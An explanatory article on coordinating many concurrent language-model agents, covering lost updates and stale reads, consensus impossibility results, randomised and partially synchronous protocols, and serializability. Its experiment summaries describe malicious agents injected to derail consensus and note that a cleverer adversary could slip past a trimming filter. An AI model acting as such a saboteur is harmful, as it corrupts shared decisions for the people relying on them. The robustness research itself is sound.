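# Monitoring and coordinating many AI agents that run at once under unpredictable scheduling

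## Why the order of actions matters when many agents run at once

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads input, reasons about it, acts and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it finishes the task or gives up. One agent can fix a bug, reconcile an invoice or restart a server. Companies now run many agents at once because a single agent is slow and can process only a limited amount of text at a time. They often give these agents access to the same code repository, database or cloud account.

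Programs that share data can each be correct and still produce a wrong result together if their steps happen in an unlucky order. Designers of operating systems and databases have worked on this problem since the 1960s. Language-model agents make it worse in one respect, because their reasoning adds a long delay between reading shared data and acting on it.

### One turn of the loop

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for coordinating agents, describes the loop as follows. Each agent has a private context containing its instructions, its own earlier output and the results of everything it has looked at. New text goes on the end, and old text stays unchanged. Shared state is everything outside the context that other agents can also reach, such as files, database rows and server settings. The agent reads or changes shared state only through tool calls, which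 are requests to a program. Between tool calls comes inference, in which the model computes its next output from the context.

When an agent reads a value, it gets a copy that doesn't update when the original changes. An agent that has read a price of 20 will keep using 20 after another agent changes the price to 25, unless something prompts it to read again or tells it about the change. Such an outdated value is usually called a stale read.

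Two agents are more likely to interfere with each other when the gap between reading and writing is longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control*, put inference at seconds to minutes and executing a tool call at milliseconds. As a rough calculation, suppose two agents each read a record, process it, and write it back, and each starts at a random moment within the same ten minutes. If the gap lasts g and the window lasts T, the chance that the two gaps overlap is 1 − (1 − g/T)². That is about 1 in 60,000 for a gap of five milliseconds and about 1 in 10 for a gap of thirty seconds.

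Conventional database software guards against changes between a transaction's reads and its writes. It locks what the transaction has read, or gives the transaction a fixed snapshot, assuming that the transaction will end soon. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that this assumption fails for agents: the time between reading and writing has no upper limit, no lock protects what the agent has read, and checking it again takes a lot of resources.

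### Two agents and a stock count

A shop's database lists 10 units of a product. Two agents, A and B, each have one sale to record. Each agent reads the count, subtracts one and writes the result back. The correct final count is 8.

Only the reads and writes touch shared state, so each agent has two steps that matter, and its read must come before its write. A *schedule*, or interleaving, is the order in which the actions of all agents take effect. The two agents here have six possible schedules.

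| Schedule | A reads | B reads | Final count | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 10 | 9 | 8 | yes |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 9 | 10 | 8 | yes |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 10 | 10 | 9 | no |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 10 | 10 | 9 | no |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 10 | 10 | 9 | no |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 10 | 10 | 9 | no |

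The count comes out right only when one agent finishes before the other begins. In the other four schedules, both agents read 10, both write 9, and one sale is missing from the record. No error message appears, and each agent's arithmetic is correct. *S-Bus* (2026) describes the general condition, in which two agents read the same version of something and both commit changes based on it, with neither reading again after the first commit. The same problem occurs in code repositories. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent speeds up a function while another fixes a bug elsewhere in the same file. Both start from the same copy, so whichever saves last overwrites the other's work.

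The six schedules are not equally likely, so the two that give the right count do not amount to a one-in-three chance of success. If one incoming message wakes both agents at once, they will probably both read before either writes. But the share of schedules that give the right count does fall quickly as agents are added. With three agents and three sales, it is 6 out of 90. With ten agents, it is about one in 655 million.

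The result also depends on what counts as a step. If the database offers "subtract one" as a single operation that nothing can interrupt, each agent has one step, so there are only two schedules, and both end at 8.

The stock count is a toy example, but Lyu and colleagues measured a less obvious case on a live cluster running Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to set up a "canary" for one of them, a trial copy that would later take a little live traffic, and match it to the version then running. A listed the services first. At 4.5 seconds B read the version, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from it. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Because A had made the list before the canary existed,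 the canary stayed on the bad version while both agents reported success.

If A had run first, B would have copied a repaired version. If B had run first, A would have found and repaired all four bad services. The fault appears only when their actions interleave, even though the agents never wrote to the same object. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly. That may be a little generous to A, whose closing check listed the new canary but dismissed it as outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have caught the fault there, but only because it happened to look at the right moment.

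It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials on ten workloads in which agents contended for the same state, but those workloads were designed to provoke collisions. Yang and colleagues studied failures that others had collected. They attribute inter-agent misalignment, a category that makes up 36.9% of the failures in one collection, to stale reads and inconsistent state. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* instead classes inter-agent misalignment among failures of cognition and coordination. It argues that collisions over shared state are largely missing from existing catalogues because the benchmarks behind them hardly test for such collisions. The second reading seems safer, because a label such as "misalignment" does not show whether an agent misunderstood another agent or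 acted on an old copy of a file. Telling the two apart requires a record of what each agent had read and when.

### Too many schedules to check

For the stock count one can write out all six schedules and look. This stops working almost at once. If k agents take n steps each, there are kn steps in all, which could stand in (kn)! orders if nothing constrained them. But each agent's own steps have a fixed order, so for each agent only one of the n! arrangements of its steps is allowed. The number of schedules is therefore

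(kn)! / (n!)^k

With k = 2 and n = 2, this gives 24/4 = 6, as in the table. Two agents that take ten steps each have 184,756 possible schedules, and three such agents have about 5.6 trillion.

A computer that checked a million schedules a second would need about 64 days for the three agents and roughly 150 million years for four. Checking every schedule is impractical even for three real agents, because trying each one means running the models. At one minute per run, the 184,756 schedules for two agents would take more than four months of nonstop running.

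The formula's count can be too high or too low. It counts many schedules separately even though they differ only in the order of unrelated steps, such as A reading one file while B writes another, and so end the same way. It also assumes that each agent's steps are known beforehand. A language-model agent chooses its next step from what it has just read, so a different order can lead to different steps, and the model may choose differently even after reading the same thing. Checking every schedule one by one remains impractical even after accounting for these problems.

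An argument that covers all schedules together does work, and the indivisible "subtract one" operation makes it very short. The count starts at 10, with no sales. Each operation lowers the count by one and raises the number of sales by one, so after any number of operations the count equals 10 minus the sales so far, regardless of which agents made them or in what order. The argument is the same length for a thousand agents as for two.

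### The terms of a guarantee

Computer scientists often frame such arguments as a contest with an *adversarial scheduler*, an imagined opponent who picks the worst possible schedule. The opponent controls only the order in which the agents' actions take effect. With the two stock agents, it would let both A and B read before either writes. If a guarantee holds against this opponent, it holds for every schedule.

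Treating the scheduler as an opponent is useful, even though server queues aren't malicious, because the real probabilities of different orders are unknown and change over time. A faster model or a busy afternoon can change which agent acts first, and an order that never came up in testing may become the usual one. The drawback is that some methods that would nearly always work in practice fail against an opponent this strong.

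Guarantees come in two kinds. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, such as agents charging a customer twice for one order. A violation occurs at a definite moment, here when the second charge goes through, and the record up to that moment is enough to prove it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who is owed a refund getting one. No finite record can prove a violation of this requirement, since an agent that has been silent for an hour may still send the money in the next minute. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If every refund must go out within ten minutes, a missed refund is a provable violation once the ten minutes are up.

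Designers need both. A group of agents that never acts will never charge anybody twice, and it satisfies the safety property perfectly.

Liveness usually depends on *fairness*, the assumption that every agent able to act eventually gets a turn. Suppose the service that runs the models always takes the shortest request first. If shorter requests keep arriving, an agent with a very long context never gets its turn, and its refund never goes out even though the agent made no mistake. Fairness rules this out but doesn't limit the wait, so even a year's delay would count as fair. Fairness also doesn't ensure safety. In the stock count, all six schedules give both agents their turns, but four still end at 9.

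### Delay, order and failure

People tend to say "timing" for three different uncertainties, and remedies for one may do little for another.

Delay is uncertainty about how long something takes. Anthropic analysed how long its coding agent Claude Code works before it stops or a person interrupts it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. Such a stretch can contain many reads and actions, so most gaps between a read and the action that depends on it are shorter, but an agent may still act at the end on a value it read at the beginning. People also add delays. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come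 from agents waiting for human input. If an agent reads a file and then asks for permission to change it, other agents can rewrite the file while it waits for an answer.

Uncertainty about order means not knowing which action will take effect first. It can arise even when delays are very short, since two agents that both answer within a second may finish in either order. It can also be absent when delays are long. If B starts only when A hands over its finished work, A comes first whether it takes a minute or a week.

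Possible failures create uncertainty about whether an agent is still running and working properly. An agent may stop (a crash fault) or behave arbitrarily, including by sending false reports (a Byzantine fault).

A crashed agent and a slow one look the same from outside. Suppose A reads the stock count of 10 and then stops responding for twenty minutes. An operator assumes it has crashed and starts a replacement, which reads 10 and writes 9. B then books its own sale and writes 8. But A was only slow, and it now resumes and writes 9, so replacing A has led to the same wrong count as before. Waiting longer before starting the replacement makes this error rarer, but no wait is long enough to rule it out if delays have no upper limit.

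### How many agents run at once

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measurements, one of which is how well the company oversees its agents. In September, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion agent decisions in the same month.

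If all those decisions came from those agents, the agents made at least 370 decisions a second, or about one every 80 seconds per agent on average. While one agent thinks for half a minute, the others make about 11,000 decisions. If each of the 30,000 agents took just one action, the number of possible orders would have more than 121,000 digits.

These are the company's own figures, for one platform. A newer figure, from October, compares working time instead. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. This ratio does not show how many agents were active at the same time.

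The number of agents running also doesn't indicate how many of them share anything. A hundred agents on one task may collide constantly, while thirty thousand in separate copies of a repository have little to collide over until somebody merges the copies. Lyu and colleagues mention a product, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job.

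## What can be guaranteed against the worst possible schedule

Suppose seven agents review a software release and must jointly approve or reject it. Each starts with its own opinion and can message the others. Computer scientists call this task *consensus*, and it has three requirements. No two working agents may reach different verdicts. If all seven start with the same opinion, that opinion must be the verdict, which rules out a protocol that always rejects. Every working agent must eventually reach a verdict. The first two requirements are safety properties, and the third is a liveness property.

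Researchers use consensus to test what a group can do under bad scheduling because many other tasks require agreement. Databases that took part in the same transaction must all keep its results or all discard them. A group must also agree when it elects a leader or declares a silent member dead.

### Three assumptions about time

The guarantees a group can make depend on what it can assume about delay. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes delay with two numbers, the longest time a message can take and the largest factor by which one participant can run faster than another.

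- In a *synchronous* system both limits exist and everyone knows them. An agent that has not answered in time has failed.
- In an *asynchronous* system neither limit exists, so silence proves nothing.
- In a *partially synchronous* system the limits exist but nobody knows them, or they are known but hold only from some unknown moment on.

Dwork and colleagues explain the difference as a game between a designer and an opponent. In the synchronous case, the opponent names the limit and the designer then writes a protocol for it. If the limit is unknown, the designer writes the protocol before the opponent names the limit. In the remaining case, the opponent names the limit, the designer writes the protocol, and the opponent then picks when the limit takes effect. Before that time, called the *global stabilization time*, messages may arrive late or not at all.

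A hosted model fits this last description fairly well if it usually answers within a minute but sometimes has an outage. An agent that waits for a person's approval is closer to the asynchronous case, because the person may be away for an unknown length of time.

### What the opponent sees and controls

A weak opponent fixes the whole schedule in advance, while a stronger one watches the run and picks each step in response to what the agents do. The difference matters only if agents make random choices, which language-model agents usually do by sampling their output. If the agents are deterministic, an opponent who knows their inputs can work out beforehand everything they will do, and so gains nothing by watching.

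Opponents that react also differ in how much they see. The scheduler in Michael Ben-Or's 1983 work, discussed below, may use the full state of every participant. *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2019) defines a scheduler that sees who sends a message to whom and when, but not what the message contains. A server queue that puts short requests first resembles this scheduler because it reacts to the agents without reading their messages.

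Geffner and Halpern define an adversary as the combination of a set of malicious agents, the protocol those agents follow, and the protocol the scheduler follows. Such an adversary can have one agent send a false report and then delay an honest agent's correction until someone has acted on the report.

The scheduler can influence the outcome even when every agent is honest. In an example from Geffner and Halpern, two agents send their inputs, 0 and 1, to a trusted mediator, which sends both agents whichever input arrived first. The two agents always output the same number, but the scheduler decides which number it is. Similarly, if a coordinator takes the first answer from a team of agents, the team always ends up with a single verdict, but that verdict may depend on which server was less busy.

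Geffner and Halpern's main result is that n agents can replace the trusted mediator by exchanging messages, with the same results, if n > 4t, where t is the number of malicious agents. If a small probability of error is acceptable, n > 3t is enough. Seven agents can therefore tolerate one malicious member, or two with a small probability of error. Geffner and Halpern also prove that when n > 3t, malicious agents can disrupt the construction only by keeping honest agents from finishing, so any honest agent that finishes has the correct output.

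### Why one possible crash is enough

The best-known limit on agreement comes from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985). In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, they proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one participant may stop. This holds even when the network delivers every message exactly once, no participant lies, and the protocol only needs some participant to eventually decide. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on Nancy Lynch's work, recounts that the three had been looking for an algorithm as well as an impossibility proof.

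The proof concerns *configurations*, which are snapshots of every agent's internal state and all messages still in transit. A configuration is *undecided* if either verdict is still possible, depending on the schedule, and *settled* if only one is possible, even if no agent knows that yet.

**Some starting configuration is undecided.** Suppose instead that the seven opinions always fix the verdict. We can line up starting configurations from "all reject" to "all approve", changing one agent's opinion at a time. The first leads to rejection and the last to approval, so somewhere in the line two neighbours lead to different verdicts. These two differ only in the opinion of one agent, P. If P stops before it sends anything, the other six must still decide, because the protocol tolerates one crash. But they cannot observe any difference between the two configurations, so they give the same verdict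 in both, which contradicts the supposition.

**The opponent can deliver any waiting message and keep the group undecided.** In an undecided configuration where a message m is waiting for agent P, the opponent can deliver m at once or let other steps happen first. If delivering m settled the verdict in every case, some deliveries would settle it as "reject" and others as "approve", since both verdicts are still possible. There would then be two configurations, one step apart, where delivering m leads to rejection in the earlier one and approval in the later one. Some agent has to take the step between them, which is the critical step.

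If an agent other than P takes the critical step, that step and the delivery of m involve different agents, so both orders end in the same configuration. But one order passes through a configuration already settled as "reject", and the other ends in one settled as "approve", so this case is impossible.

If the critical step belongs to P, P could fall silent just before taking it. The others must reach a verdict without P, because P may have crashed. But P could just be slow and resume after they decide. If P then receives m first, the verdict has to be "reject". If P takes the critical step and then receives m, the verdict has to be "approve". The others have already settled on one verdict, so one of these continuations contradicts it. The critical step therefore can't belong to P either, so the supposition is false.

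**The opponent repeats this forever.** It serves the agents in rotation. At each agent's turn, it first schedules whatever other steps are needed to keep the group undecided, then delivers the oldest message waiting for that agent. Every agent gets infinitely many turns and receives all its messages, so the schedule is fair. No agent crashes in this run, yet the group never decides, because the protocol must be ready to decide without any one member in case that member has crashed.

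Fischer and colleagues concluded that every asynchronous protocol for committing a transaction has a "window of vulnerability", a period when one slow participant can make all the others wait indefinitely.

### What the proof leaves open

The endless schedule exists, but nothing in the proof suggests that it is likely. To produce it, an opponent has to choose step after step with exact knowledge of the whole group, and real queues don't schedule steps this way. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may still be solvable in practice. They also gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of participants are alive at the start and none dies during the run.

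Safety can also still be guaranteed. A group can easily follow a protocol that never produces two verdicts under any schedule, as long as the group accepts that the protocol may sometimes produce none.

The proof assumes deterministic participants, but its result can still apply to language-model agents, which aren't deterministic. The program that counts the agents' votes and starts replacements is usually deterministic, and random wording in an agent's messages doesn't help unless the protocol uses the randomness to break a tie.

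A fast network alone doesn't guarantee consensus either. *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) extended the impossibility result. As Dwork and colleagues summarise it, consensus that survives one crash is impossible without limits on both message delay and the relative speed of the processes. For agents, the limit on relative speed is harder to obtain, because messages may arrive in milliseconds but nobody can say how long the recipient will take to process them.

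The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around the result: randomisation, timing assumptions, failure detectors (components that report suspected crashes) and stronger synchronisation operations than plain messages. The trade-offs are clearest for randomisation and timing assumptions.

### Flipping coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, lets each participant flip a coin when the group is stuck. For seven agents, of which up to three may crash, his protocol repeats this round:

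1. Each agent sends its opinion to all and waits for four opinions. If all four are the same, it proposes that verdict to everyone. Otherwise it announces that it has no proposal.
2. Each agent waits for four of these announcements. If all four propose the same verdict, it decides on that verdict. If only some do, it adopts the proposed verdict as its opinion. If none does, it flips a coin for its new opinion.

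An agent waits for four messages because three agents may be dead, and waiting for a fifth message could take for ever.

Safety doesn't depend on timing, because any two groups of four agents out of seven share at least one member. Two agents can't propose different verdicts in the same round, since some agent would have had to send both opinions. If one agent decides to approve after receiving four proposals to approve, any other agent's four announcements include at least one of those proposals, so that agent adopts approval too. In the next round all opinions match and every agent decides.

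The coins matter only for progress. Ben-Or argues that if nobody decides in a round, the next round has some positive probability of bringing agreement, so the chance that the group runs for ever is zero. The protocol works even against a scheduler that sees everything, because the scheduler can't predict future coin flips.

Reaching agreement by coin flips can take many rounds. If all seven agents flip at once, their coins all match with probability 1/64; for thirty agents, the probability is about 1 in 537 million. Ben-Or acknowledges that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially, though it stays constant if at most on the order of √n of the n participants are faulty.

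In a group of language-model agents, ordinary code should probably flip the coins. If a model nearly always picks "approve" when asked to choose at random, an opponent can predict its choices and has almost as much power as it would against a deterministic algorithm.

### Waiting for a calm period

The protocols of Dwork and colleagues are safe at all times, but they guarantee a verdict only once the limits on delay start to hold. Those limits could always start to hold after a disagreement has happened, so a protocol that is correct whenever they eventually hold can't allow a disagreement at any time.

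The method uses locks and a rotating leader. With seven agents and up to three crashes, a turn works as follows. Each agent tells the leader which verdicts it can accept, and the leader proposes one that at least four agents accept. Each agent that receives the proposal *locks* it, meaning that it will accept no other verdict for now, and sends an acknowledgment. If four agents acknowledge, the leader decides on that verdict. At the end of the turn, the agents compare locks, and an agent drops its lock if it learns of a lock on the other verdict made in the same turn as its own or a later one. Then the next agent leads.

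Once a leader has decided to approve, four agents have locked approval. At most three others could still accept rejection, and a proposal needs four acceptances, so rejection can't pass. Late or lost messages can't change that. They can only leave a leader with too few answers to reach a verdict in its turn.

Once the network becomes reliable, every working agent decides within 4(n + 1) rounds, or 32 for seven agents, so the network has to stay reliable only that long. The distributed-computing conference DISC, in *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credited the paper with helping people understand that safety can hold at all times while progress happens during stable periods.

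When the limit is unknown, Dwork and colleagues' protocol makes each round one step longer than the round before, so the rounds eventually outlast the real delay, whatever it is. They reject the alternative of guessing a limit, say ten minutes, and treating any agent that takes longer as dead. If the guess is too short, the protocol may soon count every participant as faulty, and it guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty participants.

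Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that when agents rely on a leader, several malicious leaders in a row can badly delay a verdict, and that a majority may accept a mediocre answer because the leader proposed it. In their alternative, evaluator agents score the answers without a leader, and the system combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of average that dishonest evaluators can't shift far as long as most evaluators are honest.

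### How many faults seven voters survive

Dwork and colleagues proved that consensus under partial synchrony requires at least 2t + 1 participants to survive t crashes and at least 3t + 1 to survive t Byzantine participants, and that these numbers are sufficient.

A protocol for seven voting agents cannot guarantee agreement under the worst schedule if it must also survive four crashes. Three agents might want to approve and four to reject, while all messages between the two groups are delayed. Each group must decide without hearing from the other, because the other may have crashed. The groups then reach opposite decisions and find out only when the messages arrive. If the protocol has to survive only three crashes, the group of three can wait to hear from a fourth agent before it decides, which prevents this split.

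Tolerating voters that lie takes more voters than tolerating voters that crash. Suppose three of the seven may be Byzantine. Two honest agents want to approve and two want to reject. The three liars tell the first pair that they approve and the second pair that they reject, while messages between the pairs are slow. Each pair sees five voters in agreement and two silent ones that may have crashed, so the first pair approves and the second rejects. If at most two voters can lie, each voter can wait for five answers. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, and at least one of those is honest and told both sides the same thing.

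| Assumption about time | Crashes that 7 voters survive | Byzantine voters that 7 voters survive |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | any number | 2, or any number if nobody can forge signatures |
| Partially synchronous | 3 | 2, with or without signatures |
| Asynchronous, deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Asynchronous, with coin flips | 3 | 1 with Ben-Or's protocol, 2 with Bracha's |

Ben-Or's protocol needed n > 5t to handle Byzantine participants, and he wrote that he did not know whether a better bound was possible. A year later, Bracha published a protocol, cited by Fischer and colleagues, that tolerates ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ faulty participants.

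The bounds apply to the number of faulty voters, regardless of why they fail, so seven copies of one model that share a blind spot can all fail at once and exceed any bound. Consensus also doesn't make a verdict right. If five honest agents misread the release notes in the same way, the protocol will deliver their mistaken verdict.

### A slow agent or a dead one

Most groups of agents use a coordinator rather than a vote. The coordinator hands out tasks and waits for results, and the same limits apply to it. As in the stock count, a coordinator that replaces a silent worker may end up with two workers on one task. A more capable model would do no better as coordinator, because it also couldn't tell whether a silent worker had failed or was only slow.

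The theory suggests making a mistaken replacement harmless. Suppose each task has one record, which accepts the first result and rejects all later ones in a single indivisible step. The task then has at most one accepted result under every schedule, however many times the coordinator wrongly replaces a worker. Whether the task ever gets a result depends on timing. If a working agent needs some finite time, however long, and the coordinator waits a little longer after each replacement, a worker eventually finishes before its replacement starts. The record only protects what goes through it, so it can't undo outside actions such as an e-mail that both workers have already sent.

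*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) makes the same distinction. In one of its examples, two language models independently assess a patient's notes, for instance for signs of sepsis, then exchange verdicts and reasons until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. The coordination language guarantees freedom from deadlock, which means that every unfinished run can be extended to a complete one. But the limit on rounds depends on the ordinary code that counts them, and nothing guarantees that any given call to a model will return.

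### Acting at the same moment

Consensus protocols let agents reach the same decision at different times, but some jobs seem to require agents to act at the same instant. For example, two agents may have to switch a service and its client to a new data format simultaneously, because any request in between would fail.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that simultaneous action requires *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If agents A and B follow a rule under which they always switch together, then each knows, when it switches, that the other is switching too. Since both know the rule, each also knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

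If message delays have no limit, agents can't establish common knowledge by sending messages, meaning that each knows the plan, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose A proposes to switch and B receives the proposal. A doesn't know that B has it, so A can't safely switch. B confirms, but now B doesn't know whether A has the confirmation. Each further message adds one level of knowledge, but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

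No exchange of messages can guarantee that both agents switch together. Suppose k messages were enough. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it has arrived by the moment of switching, so the sender switches either way. The other agent must then switch even if the last message is still on its way, because the two always act together. So k − 1 messages are enough. Repeating this step reduces the number to zero, so the agents would have to switch without exchanging any messages. The argument works even if every message is certain to arrive eventually.

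Agents can coordinate a simultaneous switch if they share a clock and message delays have a known limit. If messages take at most ten minutes and A sends "switch at noon" at eleven o'clock, both agents know by ten past eleven that the message has arrived, and each knows that the other knows. An emptysqua.re review of the proof likewise states that such coordination is possible in a synchronous system but impossible in an asynchronous one.

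For agents, the practical solution is usually to avoid having to act simultaneously. The service can accept both formats during the changeover, or both sides can look up the format in one shared record each time, so that a single write changes it for both.

### How language-model agents do on agreement tasks

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 had language-model agents play agreement games in synchronous rounds, so every message of one round arrived before the next began. They measure how well the agents coordinate under a very favorable schedule and don't test an adversarial one.

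*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents that could write only to their neighbours. No agent was faulty. In one task, all agents had to announce the same value, 0 or 1, after a fixed number of rounds. Success ranged from 67% for Llama 4 Scout to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the task was to elect exactly one leader, success ranged from 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash did steadily worse as networks grew, and with 100 agents it solved almost nothing. In the transcripts, some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a plan they had never mentioned to their neighbours.

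This agreement task is easier than true consensus, because agents that always answered 0 would pass. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested a stricter version. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to converge on a number that one of the honest agents had started with. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Of the 600 runs with no malicious agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, the two models tested. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

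Qwen3-14B agents agreed in 75.4% of runs when their prompt did not mention malicious agents, and in 59.1% when it warned that there might be some, although there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. The malicious agents could propose anything but had to send the same message to everyone, which made them weaker than the theory allows. Success fell further. Nearly all the failures were timeouts, and the groups rarely stopped on a wrong value. The malicious agents mostly harmed liveness. The same kind of harm remains possible under Geffner and Halpern's construction, although the agents in this experiment did not use it.

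Part of the trouble may be that language-model agents, as *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) stresses, keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. In the model of Fischer and colleagues, a participant writes its decision once and can't change it. When a coordinator sees three matching answers from language-model agents, the match may be a temporary coincidence, and the agents may differ again one round later.

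Of the three experiments, the one in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) is the most useful to a designer because it tests a remedy. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while malicious agents pushed some of them toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. By the classical bound, fifteen honest agents can tolerate up to seven malicious ones. With six malicious agents, the unaided honest agents never agreed in 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

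Anand and Pappas then placed a filter in front of each honest agent. If B agents may be malicious, the filter removes the B lowest and the B highest proposals before the agent sees them. With two malicious agents, groups without the filter agreed in 80%, 10% and 0% of runs at sampling temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). Groups with the filter agreed in every run at all three temperatures. The designer doesn't need to know B exactly. When the filter was set for six malicious agents, groups also agreed in every run with four, two or none.

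Each of these percentages comes from only ten runs, and without the filter, success with two malicious agents rose from 40% to 70% and then fell to 20% as the number of rounds increased from 10 to 30. The malicious agents also had not been told about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, where it cuts. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer opponent could get past the filter by staying inside the honest range.

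The models in all three experiments are small or date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems. The advantage of fixed rules over improvisation may persist in newer models. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models as protocol designers. Both recalled a textbook protocol for synchronous consensus, but often failed at the first attempt on synchronous atomic commit, a related problem for which they had no ready solution. For now it seems wiser to let agents supply opinions and to leave counting, locking and filtering to ordinary code.

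## Keeping shared state correct while agents reason for minutes

Most groups of agents edit the same repository, update the same customer records or repair the same cluster. They don't need to vote, but their changes have to fit together. Database designers solved this problem decades ago for programs that finish in milliseconds. Their two main solutions, locking and checking for conflicts at the end, still give correct results with agents, but agents lose much more time waiting or redoing work, and on some live systems neither solution works.

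### Three ways to reach a wrong state

A *lost update*, as in the stock count that ended at 9, is a change that another agent's write erases.

A *stale read* is more general. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, defines it by the order of three events. Agent A reads an item, another agent writes a different value to that item, and A then commits its own work:

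time of A's read < time of the other agent's write < time of A's commit

A stale read can cause an error even if the agent never writes to the item it read. In Khan's example, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June. While it spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation, the customer moves the trip to 21 June. The agent then books the 14th, which is wrong even though it has overwritten nothing. A lost update is a stale read in which the agent also overwrites the change it missed.

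*Reordered tool effects* can occur even with one agent, when its actions take effect in a different order from the one in which it issued them. Khan found this in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them all at once, so the fastest call takes effect first. Khan gave models a five-step job that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. GPT-4o mini requested all five calls together in 18 turns, and they took effect out of order every time. Sometimes traffic was switched on before the database existed. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one call at a time and never had the problem.

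Khan simulated the tools' delays, so these counts don't predict how often real deployments fail. With equal delays, the calls never changed order. In every turn with several calls, the message history listed the results in the intended order even when the calls had changed order, so a developer who checked it would have seen nothing wrong. Making each call wait for the one before it removed the problem.

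### Serializability

The usual standard of correctness is *serializability*. A run is serializable if its result is the same as if the agents had run one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues split this into two requirements. Every read must return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and every object must end in the state that order would have produced. Any order is acceptable, so if a refund must go out before another agent closes the account, the designer has to require that separately.

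Since nobody can try every order and compare the results, database theory uses a *precedence graph*. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B in any of these cases:

- B reads something that A wrote.
- B overwrites something that A wrote.
- B writes to something that A read earlier.

An arrow from A to B means that A must come before B in an equivalent serial order. If the arrows form no cycle, we can list the agents so that every arrow points forward, and running them one at a time in that order gives the same result.

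Suppose agents A and B both read the stock count as 10 before either writes. Each read the count before the other changed it, so each must come before the other in a serial order. These requirements form a cycle, so no serial order can satisfy both.

This test is slightly too strict. A run without a cycle is always serializable, but some runs with a cycle are too. Suppose A reads a setting, B overwrites it, A overwrites it, and then C overwrites it, with no other reads. The graph has a cycle because A read the setting before B wrote to it, and A later overwrote B's value. But the result is the same as running A, B and C in turn, since only C's value remains.

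The test also explains the failed canary release. Agent A listed the services before agent B created the canary, so A must come before B. But B read the faulty version before A repaired it, so B must also come before A. Both constraints come from what the agents read, and together they form a cycle.

### Locking and validation

Under *two-phase locking*, an agent takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing to it. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock of either kind on it. In the usual version, each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes.

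This rules out cycles. If an arrow runs from A to B, the two agents needed conflicting locks on some item, and B got its lock only after A had finished, so A finished before B. In a cycle, every agent would have to finish before itself, which is impossible.

With *optimistic validation*, an agent works without locks and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When it finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If not, the system installs all the writes in one step. Otherwise, it discards the work and the agent starts again.

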